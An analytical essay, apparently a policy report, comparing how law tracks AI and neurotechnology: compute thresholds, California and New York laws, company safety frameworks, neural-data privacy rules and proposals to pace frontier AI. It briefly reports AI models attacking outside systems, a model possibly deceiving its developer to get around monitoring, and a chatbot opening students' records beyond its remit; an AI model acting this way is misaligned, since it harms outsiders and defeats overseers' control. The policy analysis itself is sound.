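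Developers then learned to train more capable models with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and a third of the EU threshold. V3 still beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 took about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which puts even OpenAI's leading model of August 2025 below the American threshold. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below it.

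If algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, a capability that once took $C_0$ operations takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. With a threefold yearly gain, what took $10^{26}$ operations in October 2023 would take about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ three years later. With a tenfold gain it would take $10^{23}$, a hundredth of the EU threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. It concludes that regulators must keep lowering the threshold, and that this kind of regulation fails altogether if a single consumer chip can one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

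Others want to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU figure to $10^{26}$. A single threshold cannot serve both sides' aims. Supervising only the few leading developers requires raising it as they build larger models, but catching every model that could, say, help someone make a pathogen requires lowering it as such models take less compute to train.

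Another gap is that neither the AI Act nor the revoked US order counted the compute used to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ training operations if a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ if the model can reason at length or try many times. Developers could also hide a training run by spreading it across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that this would require $31 million of hardware for a run of $10^{25}$ operations and $3.8 billion for $10^{26}$.

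Legislators expected the thresholds to become outdated and included ways to update them. The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also apply the stricter duties to a particular model below the threshold, on grounds such as the model's number of users. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. In September 2026 the threshold was still $10^{25}$. In California, a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

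### California, New York and the White House

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a rule based on model size could miss small, dangerous models. A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

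The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026.

| | What companies must do | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | California's emergency services office receives the reports; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
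| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a supervising board committee | The auditor and the committee | No legal penalty |

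California deals with internal use more clearly than the EU does. As Pistillo notes, SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

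The fines are small relative to a large company's revenue. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million and California $1 million per violation.

The Accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, since it calls for an independent external auditor, while SB 53 only makes companies disclose how far they use outside assessors. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and it mentions future laws only vaguely. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished.

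Brad Carson, who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026) that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to disclose. He wants Congress to require incident reports and guarantee access for outside auditors. He overlooks existing reporting duties in California and the EU, but OpenAI's missing report shows that a reporting duty doesn't guarantee disclosure.

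### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the investigation had begun that summer and that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

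The agency is relying on the power Congress gave it in 1938 to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A company deceives its customers if it advertises safeguards it does not use, whether it sells patent medicine or AI agents. This supports Dickinson's case for broad principles that don't need updating.

Even after an inquiry, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. It also has no general power to require tests before a company trains or releases a model. The inquiry shows that regulators can open an investigation quickly under existing law, but not yet that they can prevent an accident.

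### Company safety frameworks

Companies have written their own rules, usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place once a model has them. The company therefore doesn't need to predict when a capability will arrive, which avoids much of the problem with compute thresholds.

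The frameworks worked much as intended for biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for this risk, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent two months later, although it had no definite evidence that its model had reached that level of risk. Both companies acted faster than a legislature could have.

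Company safety frameworks are weaker when a safeguard would put the company at a disadvantage. Early versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, from February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

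The company also judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold, even in close cases such as Anthropic's research speed-up in August 2026. A framework doesn't help if managers ignore their staff's warnings. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

SB 53 makes these promises partly enforceable, because a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law. But the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

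### Where the delays come from

The intervals below separate the time people spent writing rules from the time they let pass for other reasons.

| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to publication | 39 months | Legislature |
| AI Act, from publication to powers over general-purpose models | 25 months | Choice |
| High-risk rules, postponement | 12 to 16 months | Missing knowledge |
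| California, from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 | 12 months | Choice |
| New York, from signing RAISE to its start | 12 months | Choice |
| AI Act, from powers to first requests | Under 1 month | Preparation |

The delays have overlapping causes. Legislators needed part of the 39 months because general-purpose models appeared halfway through, and companies need some notice before a law takes effect. Standards were late partly because nobody had agreed on how to test AI systems and partly because committees are slow. Still, legislators chose the waiting period that took up 25 of the roughly 64 months between the Commission's proposal and the start of its powers over general-purpose models. Congress has also largely chosen not to pass a federal statute in the United States, because it has had state laws to copy since 2025.

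Premise 3 is therefore true of new statutes, which took years while capability doubled in months. It is much less true of agencies that already had powers when the incidents happened, or of companies acting on their own rules.

The dispute over testing arose because few people knew to expect that a model might attack outsiders before its release when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in 2023. METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and California's legislators addressed internal use in legislation that September. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not settle the dispute.

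## How law follows neurotechnology

Premise 3, that rules develop more slowly than capability, is mostly false for brain implants, because a company needs permission before the first operation. It is much closer to true for headsets sold without medical claims and for the recordings they make.

### From animal tests to approval

In the United States, a company first tests an implant in the laboratory and in animals. It then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an investigational device exemption, which lets doctors use an unapproved device on people in a study. The FDA has 30 days to respond, and an ethics board must also approve the study.

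The company next runs a feasibility study, often with ten people or fewer, to find faults while the design can still change. The pivotal trial is larger, and the company defines success in advance. If the results are good, the company applies for premarket approval, which requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. After approval, the company must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can order further studies.

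Reuters reported that the FDA rejected Neuralink's first request for a human trial in 2022, partly because the implant's threads might move within the brain. The agency allowed a trial in May 2023, and many of the first patient's threads then slipped out of place. The FDA had identified roughly this risk, but its review didn't prevent the fault. Because the trial was small, only one person had the implant when the fault appeared. Three and a half years after the FDA allowed the trial, Neuralink still cannot sell its implant.

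Some devices take a shorter regulatory route. Precision got clearance for its temporary array by showing that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The FDA approved the Argus II retinal implant in 2013 under an exemption for rare conditions, which requires probable benefit rather than full proof of effectiveness. None of these routes requires a company to support its device for the patient's lifetime, so approval did not protect Argus II users when Second Sight stopped making repairs.

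In the European Union, several bodies share the role that the FDA has in the US. National authorities and ethics committees permit trials, and a "notified body", which a government has designated to certify products, examines the evidence before a company can sell an implant. In China, the National Medical Products Administration decides. NSCEB (2026), a US congressional commission on biotechnology, treats China's approval in March of the first commercial BCI implant as a sign that its state strategy is working. The approval doesn't show that Chinese standards are lower, because the device, NEO, is simpler and less invasive than Neuralink's.

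Approval works best for a product that stays the same, but companies keep changing their decoders. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan states what the company may change and how it will test each change. A company could then retrain a decoder without a new application, but would normally need one if the decoder began to infer mood as well as movement.

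### Headsets that make no medical claim

In the United States, a product's intended use, its maker's claims and its risks determine whether it counts as a medical device, according to The Regulatory Review's *Navigating Neurotechnological Regulations*. A company that sells a headset to diagnose epilepsy therefore needs the FDA's permission, but it probably would not need it to sell the same electrodes as a meditation aid.

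EU law partly closes this gap. It requires a notified body to review devices that stimulate the brain through the skull, even if the maker claims no medical benefit (Nexithon Technologies, *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation*, 2026). But a headset that only records brain activity can still avoid device review, and its main risk is to privacy.

A Neurorights Foundation survey of 30 consumer companies found that all but one had unrestricted access to their users' brain data, and two-thirds could share it with others. The US health privacy law mainly binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it rarely applies to companies that sell headsets directly to the public. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, and that its rule on reporting breaches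 of health data probably applies too. But the agency has to argue each case separately.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers brain recordings that someone could link to a person. It gives extra protection to listed categories such as health data, but neural data is not on the list. A recording made for a diagnosis would count as health data, but one from a meditation headset might not. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino argue that courts could treat neural data as sensitive anyway, as European lawyers did with genetic data before legislators added it to the list.

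### Chile's ruling on Emotiv

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that the law must specially protect "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, then brought a case against Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells EEG headsets.

Girardi had bought Emotiv's Insight headset and chosen the free licence. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), an article by José Muñoz in The Transmitter, describes the terms. Muñoz contributed to a brief on Girardi's side. Girardi could not get his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept them in its cloud, even after a user deleted an account, and could share them for purposes he had not specifically approved. Emotiv replied that he had consented and that its research data were anonymous, which would put them outside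 Chile's privacy law. Cornejo-Plaza and her co-authors doubt that the data were anonymous, because Emotiv did not explain how its method would stop someone from re-identifying users.

In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to make sure that the company's Insight headset complied with Chilean law. But the health authority concluded in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv offered it for research and personal use. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that this leaves no clear regulator for the scores and profiles such a headset produces. A bill with detailed rules was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026, four and a half years after the amendment.

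Chileans can go to court after a violation, but no agency is clearly responsible for checking consumer headsets beforehand. Some scholars think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the result. If so, the case fits Bennett Moses's view that a new device often needs no new law.

### State laws and the MIND Act

Emotiv also made the gaming headset that Martinovic and colleagues used in 2012 to extract hints about volunteers' banks and PINs. Twelve years later, Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data. Its sponsor, Cathy Kipp, was worried about future decoders as well as current ones. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) quotes her question about data collected today: "what can you read from it five years from now".

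Colorado and three other states added neural data to existing privacy laws, but their definitions of it differ. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares them.

| State | In force | Activity covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data used, or intended, to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Nothing inferred from non-neural information; stricter rules only when a company infers characteristics |
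| Montana | October 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | No data on movement, breathing or pupils; may bind only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord | No data from other nerves |

A headband that records brain activity, a wristband that picks up nerve signals on their way to the hand, and a watch that measures heart rate could all produce the same estimate of a person's stress. Connecticut's law covers only the headband, while California's probably also covers the wristband. Colorado's may cover none of the three, because companies rarely use such data to identify people, and Montana's may not bind any of their makers.

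Enforcement may also vary. Most of the neural-data bills that states considered in 2026 would rely on the state attorney general, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), but bills in Illinois and Vermont would also let individuals sue.

Three Democratic senators introduced a federal bill, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, in September 2025. The bill would give the FTC a year to study how existing law covers neural data and where it has gaps, and would have the White House science office write guidance for federal agencies. It would not restrict companies directly. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* explains that the study would also include "other related data", such as a heart rate from which a company infers excitement.

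The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The proposed study is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, but it has not begun.

### Definitions that protect too little

Victory argues that no definition of neural data gets the scope right. A broad definition could cover typing on a keyboard, because the nervous system takes part in nearly everything the body does, while a narrow one leaves out other data that reveal the same thing. Solove (2026) goes further in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, arguing that no law on neural data alone can protect the privacy of the mind, because companies can learn so much about people's mental activity from other data.

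This objection gets stronger as AI improves. If a model learns to infer depression from someone's voice or typing, a law that covers only nerve signals will protect people less each year.

Muñoz would therefore regulate how people use brain data rather than where it came from, which he thinks would also spare basic researchers needless restrictions. California has moved in this direction with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It restricts workplace AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Its ban on employers collecting neural data starts in January 2027, with exceptions for safety and for some defence and aerospace work. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces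 and schools.

Rules about use are harder to enforce because regulators can more easily find out what a company has stored than what it has inferred. They also do little about Kipp's worry. A company with ten years of recordings may obey every rule on their use and then go bankrupt, and the buyer of its assets may be less careful or operate in another country. Limits on how long companies can store recordings would deal with that risk, and no one would have to predict what later decoders will reveal.

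### International recommendations

UNESCO began work on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2019, and its member states adopted a Recommendation in November 2025. According to a guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions, the Recommendation covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart-rate variability and skin conductance. Under the Recommendation, employers should use neurotechnology only if workers actively opt in and can leave at any time. It also calls on governments to ban marketing to people through neurotechnology while they sleep, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy.

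None of this binds governments or companies. Marchant favours soft law partly because people can write it quickly, but this text took six years, including two years of drafting and negotiation among 194 states. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) questions the text's emphasis on informed consent, since people may not understand what a system could infer about them. A worker who agrees to fatigue monitoring may not know that the same recording could suggest a neurological illness.

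In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that governments prohibit the coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems, including brain-based lie detection. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) notes that this advice is not binding. By then, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu, police in Dubai had already used EEG responses to press suspects to confess.

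### Rules written before the capability

In November 2026 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. It proposes rules for BCIs that would give healthy people abilities beyond the normal human range. According to Nexithon Technologies, the report found that no BCI on sale had robustly done this under real-world conditions. Neuralink's trial participants can reportedly move a cursor faster than able-bodied people, but this is one narrow task and their implant is not on sale.

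The report draws on nine interviews with researchers and company staff and a workshop on seven scenarios. The experts expected better control of external devices to come first, followed by speech decoding without surgery. They thought new senses and enhanced thinking would take longer, but the report gives no dates.

Its main proposal is to regulate each use of a BCI separately. Regulators would ask which ability a device affects, who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people can really refuse. The same headset might help a stroke patient recover or monitor a healthy office worker, so a single rule for that type of headset would treat two very different situations alike. Rules based on use should also hold up better if lawmakers guess wrong about hardware than America's royalty scheme for digital recorders did.

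Nexithon objects that the urgent problems don't depend on augmentation. Organisations are already trying out BCIs to monitor fatigue in aviation and mining, and a worker who is told that the headband is optional may still suspect that promotion depends on wearing it. This is a fair criticism of the report's focus, but several of the report's recommendations would help these workers too, especially the right to refuse and the protection of neural data. The proposals on augmentation are early, but legislators could still take so long over them that the devices arrive first.

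### Devices, models and cloud services together

The European Group on Ethics made a different criticism of data laws in its September 2026 statement. It wants governments to look at whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that together record, interpret and influence mental activity. The state laws illustrate this concern. Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* reports that Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, said the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect the data but do not regulate the algorithms that use it.

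Deleting one person's recordings, as Chile's court ordered, has little effect on a decoder that has already learned from thousands of users. The company can keep using that decoder, including on people who never gave it training data. A user's consent covers only their own recordings, so it gives them no influence over how the finished system adapts to other people.

Existing law can sometimes apply to the model too. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A regulator could seek the same remedy for a decoder in a meditation headset if the company had kept records of the data used to train it. Deleting the decoder in a speech implant would be much harder to justify, because patients could lose their ability to talk.

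## Slowing capability and speeding up protection

People can stop AI from getting further ahead of oversight by slowing capability or by speeding up oversight. If capability doubles every $d$ years and oversight lags by $L$ years, the current model is $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the last one that anybody adequately checked, so doubling $d$ helps exactly as much as halving $L$. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls slowing capability "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with safety progress and risk evaluation.

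Amodei's proposals mostly concern $d$. Two older ideas concern $L$: building protective technologies first, and connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

### From the pause letter to pacing

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If companies refused, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

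Amodei compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The acceleration of 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that the time had come. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They left open when those tools should be used. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, lists other appeals from the same year, including one from the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates for a global slowdown.

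Amodei's September essay proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal.

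### Five principles for legislation

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details of the first four. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a public release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

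The speed limit is the most novel part. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human involvement or understanding. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

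A law like this needs a way to check that a company has waited. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the company compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and file it with an auditor. The waiting period starts then, and until it ends the company may use that version only for safety testing. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the company cannot file one model and use another. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early, for example to counter a model that was already doing harm.

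For the fifth element, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safety has improved enough, but like the thresholds for training compute, a cap limits progress less as algorithms improve.

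Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions from Amodei. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass laws stricter than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI legislation.

### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these principles. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic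 has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

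The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, and the delayed model will benefit from them when training starts.

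A little algebra shows why waiting periods have a larger but still limited effect. Suppose that during a wait of $w$ days, the previous model lets researchers work at a fraction $f$ of the speed the new one would allow. Each wait then costs $w(1-f)$ days of progress, and over $n$ generations of models the total delay is

$$n \, w \, (1-f)$$

If each of ten generations has a 60-day wait, and the previous model is 80% as useful as the new one, the total delay is 120 days. If research stopped completely during each wait, it would be 600 days.

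Forecasters have made more detailed estimates. The first two rows below come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sources assume that a company applies the wait to every new model.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later |
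| Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Superintelligence | 37 days later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so neither set of figures independently supports the other. If the model is roughly right, Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. Each day of waiting would add about two days of delay, so a year's delay would require waiting nearly six months.

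Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer far too small. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during every wait.

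These steps have benefits besides delay, however. Improving security before training protects the next model's weights from theft as soon as they exist, even if the model arrives at almost the same date. The waiting period also gives safety researchers two weeks with the new model before anyone uses it to build a better one. Whether Anthropic's six weeks were worth having depends on how much its security and alignment improved, which outsiders can't yet judge.

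### Rivals, unused chips and lost benefits

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. August, who audits AI systems, thinks no company or country can risk stopping first. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The year or two he wants is longer than that lead, unless China slows down too or the lead grows.

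Amodei wants to lengthen the US lead over China by restricting China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, then negotiate. He would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition allowed. On Amodei's figures, a 60-day wait, which might delay the United States by roughly four months, would not use up its lead, but a slowdown of several years without an agreement would.

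A pause can also leave a hardware overhang, because chips accumulate while nobody trains on them. annawang adds that delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang, because researchers keep finding better methods. When training resumes, capability may jump, and safety researchers never get to study the intermediate models. annawang's proposal therefore lets training continue and delays only the use of the result. Lifland's cap on research compute addresses the same problem by slowing the search for new methods. Neither proposal stops chip factories, so a company that abandoned the rules could still advance capabilities very quickly.

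People also die because of delays. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if more capable AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a four-month delay would lead to about 200,000 deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean eight billion deaths, so on average the delay would save more lives than were lost to it if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 1 in 40,000. That is a small reduction, but a delay that nobody uses well would not achieve it.

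The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, says he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slowing development makes it faster in the end. Accidents have set technologies back by more than caution would have. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country closed all its reactors.

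### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to who is making the proposal. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. He argues that each of the three steps benefits Anthropic, which would like the government to require everyone to run the tests it already runs. He also argues that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. In February 2026, the company did drop an earlier promise to pause.

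Karpf wrote before the November essay, which partly answers this objection. Amodei now asks for a law that could block Anthropic's own training runs, that states could strengthen, and that would leave the company open to lawsuits. Those terms would be odd for a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals. But a leading company still wrote the first draft, and it prefers to judge models by their safety, which suits a company with a large safety staff.

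Instead of that draft, legislators could start from three rules August proposes that would not slow anyone down: developers would register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments. To show why this matters, August describes a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar but had begun opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. August's proposals would give people more of the information they need, whatever pace of development they choose.

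Governments can also act abruptly. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. That is a much stronger restriction than any Anthropic has placed on itself, though it stops sales and not necessarily research. A statute will take longer. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may be unenthusiastic about a bill.

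### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester normally receives a finished model and a deadline. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. Any agreement to pace development depends on embedded evaluators, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company has kept to a waiting period.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive material. Such removals can leave readers with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it, as happened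 with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Karpf asks who will pay them, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's misleading accounts.

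METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which avoids the Enron problem but not the jobs problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is also too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these people. METR has still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, which partly answers these criticisms.

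Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That would solve the problem of size, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to want them to trust the models. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

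Amodei cites banking as a precedent because government supervisors work inside large banks. Karpf replies that they are there because the law requires it. The funding also differs, since the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks a fee and pays its examiners itself, so banks bear the cost without choosing who inspects them. US law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from joining a bank they oversaw. A public body could run AI evaluation in the same way, and the law Amodei wants would make that easier. Evaluators would still need the power to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

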